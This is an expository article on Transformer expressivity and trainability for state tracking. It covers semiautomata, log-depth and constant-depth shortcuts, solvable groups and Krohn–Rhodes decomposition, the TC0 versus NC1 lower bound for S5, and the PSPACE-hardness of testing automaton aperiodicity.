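# Whether gradient-based training finds the parallel shortcuts that exist for Transformers

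## Sequential tasks, Transformers and the question

State tracking is the task of working out what state something is in after a series of changes, such as the final order of five objects in a row after 100 shuffles. A person would do the shuffles one at a time, noting the new order after each. A recurrent neural network can work in the same way, because it processes its input one item at a time and updates an internal memory after each. A Transformer, the type of network behind most current large language models, takes in the whole list of shuffles at once and passes it through a fixed number of layers. A Transformer with 12 layers can't carry out 100 steps in sequence if each step needs the result of the one before.

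A language model can get round this by writing out the order after every shuffle and reading its own notes, as in a chain of thought. Doing the task in a single pass without notes is harder. For that case, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a Transformer with far fewer layers than there are steps can give the right answer every time, provided that its weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) have the right values. They also trained small Transformers by the usual method and reached accuracies above 99 per cent. This success is puzzling because theorems in computer science show that no efficient method can solve several problems closely related to finding such weights.

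### Semiautomata

The standard description of such tasks is the semiautomaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. Write Q for the set of states, Σ for the set of input symbols and δ for the rule. From a starting state q_0 the machine moves through the states

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), for t = 1, …, T,

where σ_t is the symbol at step t and T is the length of the sequence. (An automaton proper also attaches an output to each state, such as "accept" or "reject".)

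The smallest interesting example is parity. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two input symbols, also 0 and 1. The symbol 1 flips the state and the symbol 0 leaves it unchanged. If the state starts at 0, it is 1 exactly when the number of 1s so far is odd. For example, the input 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 produces the states 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Each state depends on every symbol so far, so misreading a single symbol makes every state from that point on wrong.

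A resettable memory bit also has two states, but its symbols are "write 0", "write 1" and "do nothing". The state is the last value written, so earlier symbols don't matter.

The bounded line, which the literature calls a gridworld, lies somewhere between the two. A walker stands on one of n cells in a row, and the symbols L and R move it one cell left or right, except that a move into a wall has no effect. On the web page that accompanies their paper, Liu and colleagues compare the sequences LLRR and LRLR. From cell 1, LLRR leads to cell 3 and LRLR to cell 2, because the wall blocks both L moves in the first sequence but only one in the second. From cell 3, both sequences lead back to cell 3.

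The shuffling task has the same structure. Its states are the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders of five objects, and its symbols are the shuffles that may appear in the list.

Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a network simulates a semiautomaton at length T only if it outputs the correct sequence of states q_1, …, q_T for every possible input sequence of that length. Testing a trained network on a sample of inputs cannot establish this when there are 2^100 or more possible sequences.

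### What a Transformer does in one pass

A Transformer first turns each input symbol into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a code for its position in the sequence. Each layer then updates all the vectors in two stages.

In the attention stage, information moves between positions. For position t the layer computes a score s_{tj} for every position j up to and including t, by comparing a vector derived from position t (the "query") with one derived from position j (the "key"). It turns the scores into weights that add up to one,

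α_{tj} = exp(s_{tj}) / Σ_{k≤t} exp(s_{tk}),

and passes to position t the average, with these weights, of a third set of vectors (the "values"). Two extremes are worth keeping in mind. If all the scores are equal, position t receives a plain average over everything so far, from which one can read off, say, the fraction of 1s in the input. If one score is much larger than the rest, position t in effect copies from a single earlier position. Most layers run several such computations, called heads, next to each other.

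The feed-forward stage applies the same small network to each position's vector separately. Both stages add their result to their input vector, so later layers still have access to what earlier layers received.

Within a layer, all positions can be computed at the same time, but layers must be computed in order because each takes the output of the one below as its input. Depth, the number of layers, therefore measures how many steps the network can do one after another. More generally, depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. In a recurrent network, that chain runs along the sequence, so it is about T steps long.

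Counting layers is a little crude, because each layer contains several operations. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count elementary operations such as additions and multiplications. For Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, they find that the longest chain has at most 4,370 + 8·log₂ T operations, where T is the length of the text. Doubling T therefore adds only eight to the bound. The logarithm comes from the attention average, since adding T numbers in pairs takes log₂ T rounds. Their bound for recurrent networks has a term proportional to T.

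The obvious way to use the layers is to have each one perform one shuffle, so that layer n computes the order after the nth shuffle. Twelve layers can then handle at most twelve shuffles.

A layer could handle more than one shuffle, but it would need more width. Width is the amount of work a layer does in parallel, measured by the size of its vectors, the number of its heads and the number of units in its feed-forward network. Each of the 12 layers could, for example, handle nine shuffles at once by looking up their combined effect in a stored table. If the list draws on eight different shuffles, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the table needs 8^9 entries, about 134 million. If any of the 120 shuffles may occur, it needs about 5 × 10^18. A single layer could handle the whole list this way, but its table would be too large for any computer. So a claim that few layers suffice means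 little without a limit on width. The usual limit is that width may grow no faster than a polynomial in the sequence length and in the numbers of states and symbols.

### Symbols as functions

A better approach than a giant table is to treat each symbol σ as a function on states, which takes a state q to δ(q, σ). In parity, the symbol 0 leaves both states unchanged and the symbol 1 swaps them. Applying one function after another gives a third function, their composition, which one can work out without knowing the starting state. On a line of four cells, for instance, "L then R" sends cell 1 to cell 2 and every other cell to itself. Applying the composition of the first t symbols to q_0 gives the state q_t.

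Composition is associative, so grouping does not change the result: a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃), where the symbols act from left to right. Two people could therefore split the list of 100 shuffles. One would combine shuffles 1 to 50 into a single shuffle and the other would combine 51 to 100, and neither would need to know how the objects are arranged after shuffle 50. All the constructions of shallow networks for arbitrary semiautomata start from this fact.

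The order of the symbols usually matters, unlike their grouping. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write shuffles as rows of digits. For example, 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects, and 12534 moves the third object to fifth place, the fourth to third and the fifth to fourth. Applying 42315 and then 12534 to ABCDE gives DBAEC, while applying them in the opposite order gives EBDAC.

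Every shuffle can also be undone. A set with an associative operation is a group if it contains an element that changes nothing (the identity) and every element has an inverse that cancels it. The set of all rearrangements, or permutations, of n objects is a group called the symmetric group S_n. S₃ has 6 elements and S₅ has 120. The two functions of parity also form a group, the simplest of the cyclic groups, which describe counting that wraps round after a fixed number of steps. A write to the memory bit has no inverse because it erases the old value, so that machine's functions form only a semigroup, which requires only associativity. Unlike S₅, S₃ breaks down into cyclic pieces, and this difference directly affects how few layers are enough.

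The word problem for a group is to compute the product of a sequence of its elements. For S₅, this is the shuffling task again. It has become the standard test in this field because many other tracking tasks, including simulating finite automata and evaluating Boolean expressions, can be converted into tracking permutations of five objects. Li and colleagues explain that this follows from David Barrington's 1986 work.

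### Training on a loss

Nobody sets the weights of a working Transformer by hand. Training starts from random weights and improves them little by little against a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. In the set-up of Liu and colleagues, the network gives at each position t a probability Y_{t,q} for every state q, and the loss for a sequence is

L(θ) = (1/T) Σ_t log(1 / Y_{t,q_t}),

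where θ stands for all the weights and q_t is the true state. A network that is certain and right has a loss of zero. One that spreads its bets evenly over the 120 orders of five objects has a loss of log 120, about 4.8.

At each step, the computer draws a batch of random sequences, uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to the weights lowers the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. This is gradient descent, and Liu and colleagues use a refined version called AdamW. Their training targets give the true state after every symbol. These labels help a good deal, because if the target gave only the final order, the network would have to learn the intermediate states without labels.

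Gradient descent is a local method that uses the slope of the loss at the current weights. A downhill path from random initial weights may not lead to the best weights, or even to good ones.

### Existing, being findable and being found

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether some setting of the weights solves the task, whether any efficient method could find such a setting, and whether gradient descent, as used in practice, finds one.

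Most Transformer theory is about what solutions exist, which the literature calls expressivity. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested seven theories of what Transformers can do against the behaviour of trained networks. Only one of the seven is about what training can learn. They found that predictions that a task is hard came true much more often than predictions that it is easy. Their explanation is that a prediction that a task is easy usually rests on a hand-designed network, which training is not guaranteed to find.

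The gap can be wide even in a simple case. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes an artificial language in which every text is a single symbol repeated. For any number of distinct symbols, weights chosen by hand can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Yet when a Transformer with over 100 million weights was trained on this language, learning became harder and harder as the number of symbols rose from 1,024 to 131,072.

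Parity is the example theorists cite most, because Transformers can express it but several experiments have failed to train them to compute it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the failure to the fact that flipping any input bit flips the answer. They prove that for long inputs, tiny changes to the weights of such a Transformer turn it into a quite different function, so good weights sit at isolated points that training is unlikely to hit. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove that a random starting point almost surely misses the weights that compute parity at all lengths. Both results concern networks that give one answer per string, as string length grows without limit. Liu and colleagues succeeded in training on parity at a fixed length of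 100, with a label at every position. Whether gradient descent finds a solution thus depends on the details of training as well as the task.

Complexity theory studies whether any efficient method could find the weights, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) considers the general problem of finding weights that bring a given network's total error on given data below a target. It shows that this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The task also depends on what information the method has. If it has the full rule δ, the problem is one of design, but if it has only examples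 of inputs and states, it must also work out what the machine is.

Worst-case results like these show, usually assuming a widely believed conjecture, that no method solves every instance efficiently. They leave open how hard any particular instance is. For example, school timetabling is intractable in the worst case, but schools can still produce timetables.

If gradient descent finds good weights for some semiautomaton in a reasonable time, then good weights exist and an efficient method can find them, at least for that case. But a proof that good weights exist, such as a proof that a 12-layer Transformer can track 100 shuffles, does not show that any method could find them without an astronomical search, or that training would find them even if a better method could.

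## What a parallel shortcut is and when one exists

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each sequence length T, that each simulate a given semiautomaton exactly at their own length. The depth of these networks must be o(T), meaning that depth divided by T approaches zero as T grows. A Transformer that uses layer t to compute the t-th state is not a shortcut, because it needs T layers.

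The definition concerns how depth grows with sequence length, so it applies to a family of networks, one for each length, rather than to a single network. A 12-layer network that handles 100 shuffles could belong to a shortcut, or to a family that needs 120 layers for 1,000 shuffles. The weights may also change completely from one length to the next, so each network in a shortcut may fail on sequences longer than those it was built for.

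Limiting only the depth allows some useless solutions, such as a single layer with one giant table for the whole sequence. Another cuts the sequence into √T blocks of √T symbols and gives each block a layer. Its depth is √T, which is o(T), but each layer needs a table with |Σ|^√T entries, where |Σ| is the number of symbols. With eight different shuffles, that is 8^10 (about a billion) entries at T = 100 and 8^100 at T = 10,000. Liu and colleagues rule out both kinds of table by limiting the width to a polynomial in T, |Σ| and the number of states |Q|, so a network has to use how the symbols compose.

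### Combining blocks in pairs

Every semiautomaton has a log-depth shortcut. The construction relies on associativity, which lets a network combine neighbouring symbols into pairs, pairs into fours and fours into eights.

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and can be rearranged by two shuffles. R moves the last object to the front, so ABC becomes CAB, and S swaps the first two, so ABC becomes BAC. Each shuffle can be written as three digits, where the i-th digit gives the new place of the i-th object, so R is 231 and S is 213. The example input is R, S, R, R, S, R, S, R.

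At the start, each position holds the row for its own symbol. In layer 1, each position fetches the row one place back and composes it with its own, applying the earlier row first. In layer 2 it fetches from two places back, and in layer 3 from four. A position with nothing to fetch uses 123, the shuffle that changes nothing.

| Position | Symbol | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | Order of the objects |
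|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R = 231 | 231 | 231 | 231 | CAB |
| 2 | S = 213 | 132 | 132 | 132 | ACB |
| 3 | R = 231 | 321 | 213 | 213 | BAC |
| 4 | R = 231 | 312 | 321 | 321 | CBA |
| 5 | S = 213 | 132 | 231 | 312 | BCA |
| 6 | R = 231 | 321 | 132 | 123 | ABC |
| 7 | S = 213 | 132 | 123 | 213 | BAC |
| 8 | R = 231 | 321 | 123 | 321 | CBA |

After layer 1, position 8 holds 321, the combined effect of symbols 7 and 8. In layer 2 it fetches 321 from position 6, which covers symbols 5 and 6. The two cancel, giving 123. In layer 3 it fetches 321 from position 4, which by then covers symbols 1 to 4, and the result turns ABC into CBA. Applying the eight shuffles one at a time gives the same order.

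All positions do this at once, so three layers produce all eight states. The entries in the middle columns are the effects of blocks of shuffles, which are the same for any starting order. For example, position 5 after layer 2 holds the effect of symbols 2 to 5, which does not depend on symbol 1. Positions 5 to 8 therefore get their states only in the last layer, while positions 1 to 4 have theirs after layer 2.

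After layer ℓ, each row covers the last 2^ℓ symbols, or all of them if there are fewer. So log₂ T layers, rounded up, are enough for T symbols, which means seven layers for 100 symbols and 20 for a million. The argument holds even if the symbols' maps have no inverses. On the line of four cells, we can write each map as a row whose i-th digit is the cell that cell i leads to. L is then 1123, R is 2344, and "L then R" is 2234.

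In the Transformer that Liu and colleagues build, two attention heads fetch the values. The code for position t is a point on a circle at angle πt/T, and the attention score between two positions is highest when their points coincide. One head matches each position with itself. The other rotates the codes by a fixed angle so that each position matches the one 2^(ℓ−1) places back. Large weights make the best match dominate the average, so each head in effect copies from a single position.

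The feed-forward stage composes the two rows. It has one unit for each pair of states (q, q′). Each unit is active only if the earlier block sends q to q′, and it passes on the state to which the later block sends q′. For five states, this takes 25 units, while a table of all pairs of functions on |Q| states would need |Q|^(2|Q|) entries, or about 9.8 million.

Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues shows that a Transformer can simulate any semiautomaton at length T with depth ⌈log₂ T⌉, two heads, vectors of 2|Q| + 2 numbers and a feed-forward width of |Q|² + |Q|, although one sublayer in the proof uses about four times that width. The largest weights are on the order of 10T·√(log |Q| + log T), or about 2,500 for T = 100 and five states.

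For tracking the order of five objects, |Q| is 120, so the theorem gives vectors of 242 numbers and a width of 14,520. But five digits are enough to specify a shuffle of five objects, and representing shuffles that way reduces the vectors to 12 numbers and the width to 30. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained had vectors of 512 numbers and a width of 512, more than enough for this smaller construction.

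### Counting instead of composing

Some semiautomata need far fewer layers than this, because attention can add up many positions at once as well as copy from one.

Parity takes a single layer because it depends only on the number of 1s so far. At position t, an attention head with equal scores outputs that number divided by t. To make the divisor the same at every position, Liu and colleagues add a padding symbol at the front. Its score at position t is log(2T − t), while all other scores are 0. The exponentials sum to t + (2T − t) = 2T, so each input symbol gets weight 1/(2T), and the head outputs the count divided by 2T.

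The feed-forward stage then uses a lookup to convert the count into its remainder after division by 2. Each possible count has its own group of four units, and the output weights attach the right answer to each group. With 100 symbols there are 101 possible counts, so about 400 units are enough. For counting modulo n, the general bound is a width of 4nT, with vectors of only three numbers. The factor T comes entirely from the lookup and disappears if the network can use sine units, because a sine repeats at regular intervals, as the remainder does.

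The same layer handles any finite group in which order doesn't matter, because every such group is a combination of cyclic counters that can run in parallel.

In S₃, the group of shuffles of three objects, order matters: the rotation R followed by the swap S gives a different result from S followed by R. Counting still works after a small adjustment. A rotation made after a swap has the same effect as the opposite rotation made before it. For example, S then R gives 321, and so does R backwards then S. We can therefore move all the rotations to the front if we reverse each one every time it passes a swap.

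1. For each position, count the swaps so far and take the remainder modulo 2.
2. Give each R the value +1 if the number of swaps before it is even, and −1 if it is odd.
3. Add up these values and take the remainder modulo 3. Call it k.
4. The order at that position is what results from rotating k times and then swapping once if the number of swaps so far is odd.

In the example R, S, R, R, S, R, S, R, the five rotations have the values +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, which add up to −1, or 2 modulo 3. There are three swaps, an odd number. Rotating ABC twice gives BCA, and swapping the first two objects gives CBA, which matches the table.

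Steps 1 and 3 each take one attention stage, and the feed-forward stages do the rest, so two layers are enough for a sequence of any length. Liu and colleagues describe the same procedure for a car on a circular track that can "advance" or "reverse". Their general recipe uses four layers because it handles the changes of sign in separate layers.

### Solvable groups

The procedure for S₃ works because the rotations form a subgroup, and doing a swap, then a rotation, then undoing the swap always gives another rotation. A subgroup is called normal if this holds with any element of the group in place of the swap. If a group G has a normal subgroup N, one can track G in two stages. The first stage tracks the coarser group that remains when differences within N are ignored. The second tracks N, with its inputs adjusted according to the result of the first. For S₃, the first stage tracks the parity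 of the swaps, and the second tracks the rotations.

If N has a normal subgroup of its own, it can be broken down further. The 24 shuffles of four objects break down into counters modulo 2, 3, 2 and 2. A group is solvable if it breaks down completely into cyclic counters. By the Jordan–Hölder theorem, every way of fully breaking down a given group ends with the same pieces, much as every prime factorisation of a whole number gives the same primes.

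The group S₅ of all 120 shuffles of five objects breaks down into a counter modulo 2, which records whether the number of swaps is even, and the group A₅ of the 60 even shuffles. A₅ can't be broken down further because its only normal subgroups are itself and the identity. Since A₅ is also not cyclic, both S₅ and A₅ are non-solvable.

For a solvable group G of permutations on n objects, Liu and colleagues obtain a depth of at most 3·log₂|G|, with vectors of at most 2|G| numbers and a feed-forward width of at most 20nT|G|, where |G| is the number of elements in G and T is the number of input symbols. The depth bound doesn't depend on T. For the shuffles of four objects, it allows at most 13 layers.

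### Resets and the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition

Many semiautomata have symbols that erase information, which no group element can do. The simplest such semiautomaton is the resettable memory bit, which a one-layer Transformer can simulate. The Transformer's attention head gives later positions higher scores but penalizes every "do nothing" symbol, so the most recent write gets the highest score and the head copies its value.

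When a machine has both kinds of symbol, the shortcut combines memory and counting. Suppose parity also has a symbol "reset to 0" and the input is 1, 1, 1, reset, 1, 1, 0, 1. The first layer counts 1s and ignores resets, which gives six at the last position. The second layer looks up the count at the latest reset, which was three. The difference is three, so the state is 1. For a general group, the network keeps a running product instead of a count. To find the state, it takes the value that the latest reset wrote, undoes the running product at that reset and applies the current one. This adds two layers to the simulation of the group.

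The Krohn–Rhodes theorem (1965) extends this to all finite semiautomata by showing that a cascade of simpler machines can simulate any of them. The first machine in a cascade reads the input symbols, and each later machine reads both the symbols and the current states of the machines before it. The procedure for S₃ is a small cascade in which one machine tracks the parity of the swaps and a second reads that parity to decide whether to count up or down.

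In the version that Liu and colleagues use, each machine has at most |Q| states, and each symbol either permutes its states or resets them all to a single state. There are at most 2^|Q| machines, arranged in at most |Q| levels, and machines on the same level can run at the same time. A final lookup maps the machines' combined states to the state of the original semiautomaton.

A semiautomaton is solvable if all the permutation groups in this cascade are solvable. Each group then breaks down into modular counters, so the semiautomaton consists of counters and resettable memories, and a Transformer can handle each in one layer. The number of layers it needs to connect them depends on the semiautomaton but not on T.

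This gives Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues: Transformers can simulate every solvable semiautomaton with

- depth O(|Q|² log |Q|),
- vectors and attention width of size 2^O(|Q| log |Q|), and
- feed-forward width |Q|^O(2^|Q|) + 2^O(|Q| log |Q|) · T.

The depth is constant only with respect to T. The width is exponential in the number of states |Q|, with one doubly exponential term, so these networks meet the polynomial limit in T but not in |Q|. The bounds in the proof are enormous even for small machines. With five states, the depth bound is 3 × 25 × log₂ 5 + 35, or about 209 layers, and the feed-forward bound is above 10^23 units. Pairwise combination would need that many layers only for sequences longer than 10^62 symbols.

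These are worst-case upper bounds, and some semiautomata need far fewer layers. Two are enough for S₃, for example. But for a solvable semiautomaton at realistic lengths, Theorem 2 alone gives no reason to expect a shallower network than the one from Theorem 1. Theorem 2 also guarantees only that a decomposition exists, and computing one can be intractable, as the hardness results on known automata show.

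### The bounded line in two layers

The general theorem's bound is particularly loose for the bounded line. With nine cells, it allows about 830 layers, but Liu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that two attention layers are enough for any number of cells n and any length T.

The line is difficult because of its walls. Without them, the walker's cell would be the starting cell plus the number of R moves minus the number of L moves. With walls, this total also counts blocked moves, so it can differ from the true cell. If we knew when the walker was last at a wall, and which wall it was, we could start from that cell and add up the later moves, since none of them were blocked.

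The algorithm finds that moment from the running totals alone:

1. Add up the moves, with +1 for R and −1 for L, as if there were no walls.
2. Look back from the current position until the stretch contains n different totals.
3. Find the last time the stretch reached its highest total and the last time it reached its lowest, and take the more recent of the two. If it is the lowest, the walker was at the left wall at that time, and if it is the highest, the walker was at the right wall.
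4. Add the change in the running total since then.

Suppose a walker starts in cell 1 of four cells and follows either LLRR or LRLR. The algorithm puts extra L moves in front of the sequence so there are always enough different totals. These moves leave the walker in cell 1. If the total is 0 at the start of the original sequence, the totals leading up to it are 3, 2, 1, 0.

For LLRR the totals continue −1, −2, −1, 0. Looking back from the end, the first four distinct values are 0, −1, −2 and 1. The lowest, −2, occurred after the second move, more recently than the highest, so the walker was then at the left wall, in cell 1. The total has risen by 2 since then, which correctly gives cell 3. For LRLR the totals continue −1, 0, −1, 0, and the four values are 0, −1, 1 and 2. The lowest, −1, last occurred after the third move. The total has risen by 1 since then, which correctly gives cell 2.

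It is easiest to see why this works when no wall blocked a move during the stretch. The total and the walker's position then changed together, so n different totals mean the walker visited all n cells, including both ends. If a wall did block a move, Liu and colleagues show by a short case analysis that the walker was still at a wall at the more recent extreme.

The first layer computes the running totals as it does for parity. The second has 2n − 1 heads, one for each possible difference between −(n − 1) and n − 1. Each head finds the most recent position whose total differs from the current one by that amount. The feed-forward stage then picks out the right stretch and works out the cell. This requires finding the smallest of about n numbers, so the claim of constant depth with moderate width assumes a max-pooling operation, which returns the largest of its inputs. With ordinary units only,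 the feed-forward stage needs either a depth that grows like log n or a width of 2^O(n). Liu and colleagues also found attention patterns in trained networks that resemble such wall detectors.

### Why S₅ resists

Nobody has found a constant-depth shortcut of polynomial width for non-solvable semiautomata, and there is good reason to think none exists. The argument uses two classes of problems from circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a circuit of logic gates must be to solve a problem as its input grows.

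NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a polynomial number of gates and depth proportional to log T, where each gate takes a fixed number of inputs, say two. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates and constant depth, where each gate may take any number of inputs. TC⁰ circuits can use majority gates as well as AND, OR and NOT gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, but whether the reverse holds is an open question.

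A Transformer of constant depth and polynomial width that stores its numbers with O(log T) bits can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can compute. Most of its operations involve few numbers at a time and are easy to convert into such circuits. The attention average is harder because it adds as many as T numbers, but constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do that.

Tracking S₅ is as hard as any problem in NC¹, as Barrington proved in 1986. His proof relies on combining four shuffles. Let a be the shuffle 23451 and b the shuffle 31524, and let a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ be the shuffles that undo them. Applying a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ in that order gives 35214, which is not the identity because a and b do not commute.

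Two input bits x and y can be encoded as a list of four shuffles: a if x is 1, b if y is 1, a⁻¹ if x is 1, and b⁻¹ if y is 1, with "do nothing" wherever the bit is 0. If x is 0, only b and b⁻¹ can remain, and they cancel. If y is 0, a and a⁻¹ cancel. The list changes the order of the objects only if both bits are 1, so tracking the objects is enough to compute "x AND y".

The result, 35214, is a single cycle through all five places, as a and b are, so it can serve as a or b in the next round once the places are renamed. A NOT gate only changes shuffles already on the list, and an OR gate is an AND gate with its inputs and output negated. Each level of gates therefore makes the list at most four times as long, and a circuit of depth d becomes a list of at most 4^d shuffles. Since d is proportional to log T for problems in NC¹, the length of the list is polynomial in T.

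The trick fails in S₃. The four-step combination always gives a rotation there, and rotations commute, so a second round gives the identity whatever the bits are. In every solvable group, the combination also gives only the identity after some fixed number of rounds.

Together these facts give Theorem 4 of Liu and colleagues. Unless TC⁰ = NC¹, no Transformer with depth independent of T, width polynomial in T and O(log T) bits of precision can simulate a non-solvable semiautomaton for large enough T. Such a Transformer could solve any NC¹ problem in constant depth once the problem was turned into a list of symbols.

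A non-solvable semiautomaton can have as few as five states, although Liu and colleagues remark that the smallest example has 60, one for each element of A₅. A₅ is the group of even shuffles of five objects, so a semiautomaton can take these shuffles as input symbols and use its state to track the place of one object. Its functions form A₅, so Theorem 4 applies to it. No smaller semiautomaton can be non-solvable, because every group of permutations on four or fewer states is solvable.

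### Is TC⁰ different from NC¹?

The lower bound depends on the unproven assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which most complexity theorists believe. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) lists composition in certain non-solvable groups among the candidates for a problem in NC¹ but not in TC⁰.

A proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ still looked distant in 2026. The question was open on 10 August, when *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online collection of open problems, was last checked. The entry gives the best known bound of its kind, which Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks published in 1997: a circuit of majority-type gates with depth d needs at least n^(1 + c^(−d)) connections to compute the parity of n bits, with c about 2.41. At depth five that is roughly n^1.01, barely more than n. Separating the classes requires showing that, for some problem in NC¹, no polynomial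 number of connections is enough at any fixed depth. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), strong lower bounds are missing even for circuits of depth three.

The distance may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that a bound of the same form would separate TC⁰ from NC¹ if it held for every c above 1 and for one of the hardest problems in NC¹, such as tracking S₅.

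AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but those results concern other classes and don't decide whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. OpenAI proved that L = BPL, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Complexity and Lean* (2026). This result is about whether randomness helps computers with very little memory, and L contains NC¹. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, according to the same blog's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). That result is about circuits that compute polynomials by adding and multiplying.

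A proof that the classes differ would make Theorem 4 unconditional. If they are equal, even S₅ would have a constant-depth simulator of polynomial width, and solvability would no longer separate the automata that have such simulators from those that don't.

### Depth and width at a fixed length

Theorem 4 applies as T grows without limit, so it sets no minimum depth at T = 100. At a fixed length, a wider network can always use fewer layers. If each layer combines k blocks instead of two, each position covers the last k^ℓ symbols after ℓ layers. When shuffles of five objects are stored as five digits, the feed-forward stage needs 5^k units, up to a small factor, because it needs one for each path of k places, with five choices for each place.

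| Blocks combined per layer | Layers for 100 shuffles | Units per layer, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 25 |
| 3 | 5 | 125 |
| 4 | 4 | 625 |
| 5 | 3 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 2 | 9.8 million |

A three-layer network of ordinary width could therefore track 100 shuffles of five objects without error. Asymptotically, depth can also grow more slowly than log T. If k grows in proportion to log T, the width stays polynomial and the depth falls to the order of log T / log log T. Liu and colleagues call their Theorems 1 and 2 optimal unless the two classes coincide. This is correct for the distinction between constant and growing depth, but S₅ has shortcuts shallower than log depth.

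## The hardness of finding a shortcut for a known automaton

Theorem 2 guarantees that constant-depth shortcuts exist but doesn't give their weights. Liu and colleagues call the decomposition behind the theorem non-constructive and compare it to prime factorisation, where knowing that a number has prime factors is not enough to identify them. They find it remarkable that gradient descent succeeds in searching for the shortcuts, since "related problems" are PSPACE-hard.

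Suppose the searcher has the automaton's full transition table, which lists the next state for every state and symbol. Liu and colleagues cite Sang Cho and Dung Huynh's *Finite-automaton aperiodicity is PSPACE-complete* (1991), which proves that no efficient method can decide from such a table whether an automaton is aperiodic, for every automaton, unless all problems in the very large class PSPACE have efficient methods.

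### Aperiodic automata

An automaton is aperiodic if repeating an input word never makes it cycle through two or more states. Write q·u for the state reached from q after reading the word u, and u^r for u repeated r times. Formally, the automaton is aperiodic if there are no state q, word u and positive integer r with q·u ≠ q and q·u^r = q.

Parity fails this test because the word "1" takes state 0 to state 1, and repeating it returns the automaton to state 0. The resettable memory bit passes because repeating a word that writes a value writes the same value again.

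The bounded line also passes, because the moves L and R never make one walker overtake another. Suppose a word takes a walker from cell 2 to cell 4. A second walker who starts in cell 4 and reads the same word must end in cell 4 or further right. The first walker is also in cell 4 when it reads the word again, so no number of repetitions can bring it back to cell 2.

Aperiodic automata are those that a cascade of resettable memories can simulate without counters. The aperiodicity test therefore shows whether an automaton needs counters, but whether it has a constant-depth shortcut depends on whether its groups are solvable. Parity, for example, fails the test and still has a one-layer shortcut.

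### Why the test is hard

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. It contains all of NP. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be efficiently converted into it. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

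An obvious way to test for aperiodicity is to list all the functions that the automaton's words generate and check each for cycles of two or more states. The list can be very long. For example, a symbol that shifts n states around a circle and one that swaps two adjacent states together generate all n! permutations. Adding a third symbol that merges two states generates all n^n functions. With 20 states, the transition table has 60 entries and generates about 10^26 functions.

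*Varieties* (2015), a survey of families of regular languages, describes a method that avoids storing the list. The method guesses a word one symbol at a time and stores only the state reached from each starting state, which takes about 100 bits for 20 states. It then applies the resulting function repeatedly and checks for a cycle. By a standard result, a systematic search can replace the guessing and still use only polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. The search may take exponential time.

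To prove that the problem is also as hard as any in PSPACE, Cho and Huynh converted an arbitrary program with limited memory into an automaton that contains a counter exactly when the program accepts its input. *Regular expression star-freeness is PSPACE-complete* (Bernátsky, 1997) later gave an independent two-stage proof based on the same idea.

1. Build a set of small aperiodic automata that check a transcript of the program's run. One automaton follows the program's internal state, another follows the position at which it is reading, and there is one for the contents of each memory cell. Each symbol of the transcript is a claim such as "the program is in state s and reads x in cell k". All the automata accept the transcript only if it records a genuine run that ends in acceptance.
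2. Connect the automata in a ring with a new symbol #, which leads from the accepting state of each one to the starting state of the next. Any mistake leads to a dead state with no way out.

If the program accepts, its transcript followed by # moves each automaton's starting state to the next automaton's starting state, so the ring counts modulo its length. If it does not accept, the automata have no accepted word in common, and the ring has no cycle.

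This last step works only if the ring's length is prime. In a ring of four, the first and third automata might accept a word v while the second and fourth accept a word w. Repeating v#w# would then lead from the first automaton to the third and back, although the four accept no word in common. In a ring of prime length, repeating a word that goes round a cycle eventually makes every automaton read the same stretch. To make the length prime, the proof adds automata that accept every word.

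A program with limited memory can run for exponentially many steps. The shortest word that exposes the counter contains the whole transcript of the run, so it can also be exponentially long.

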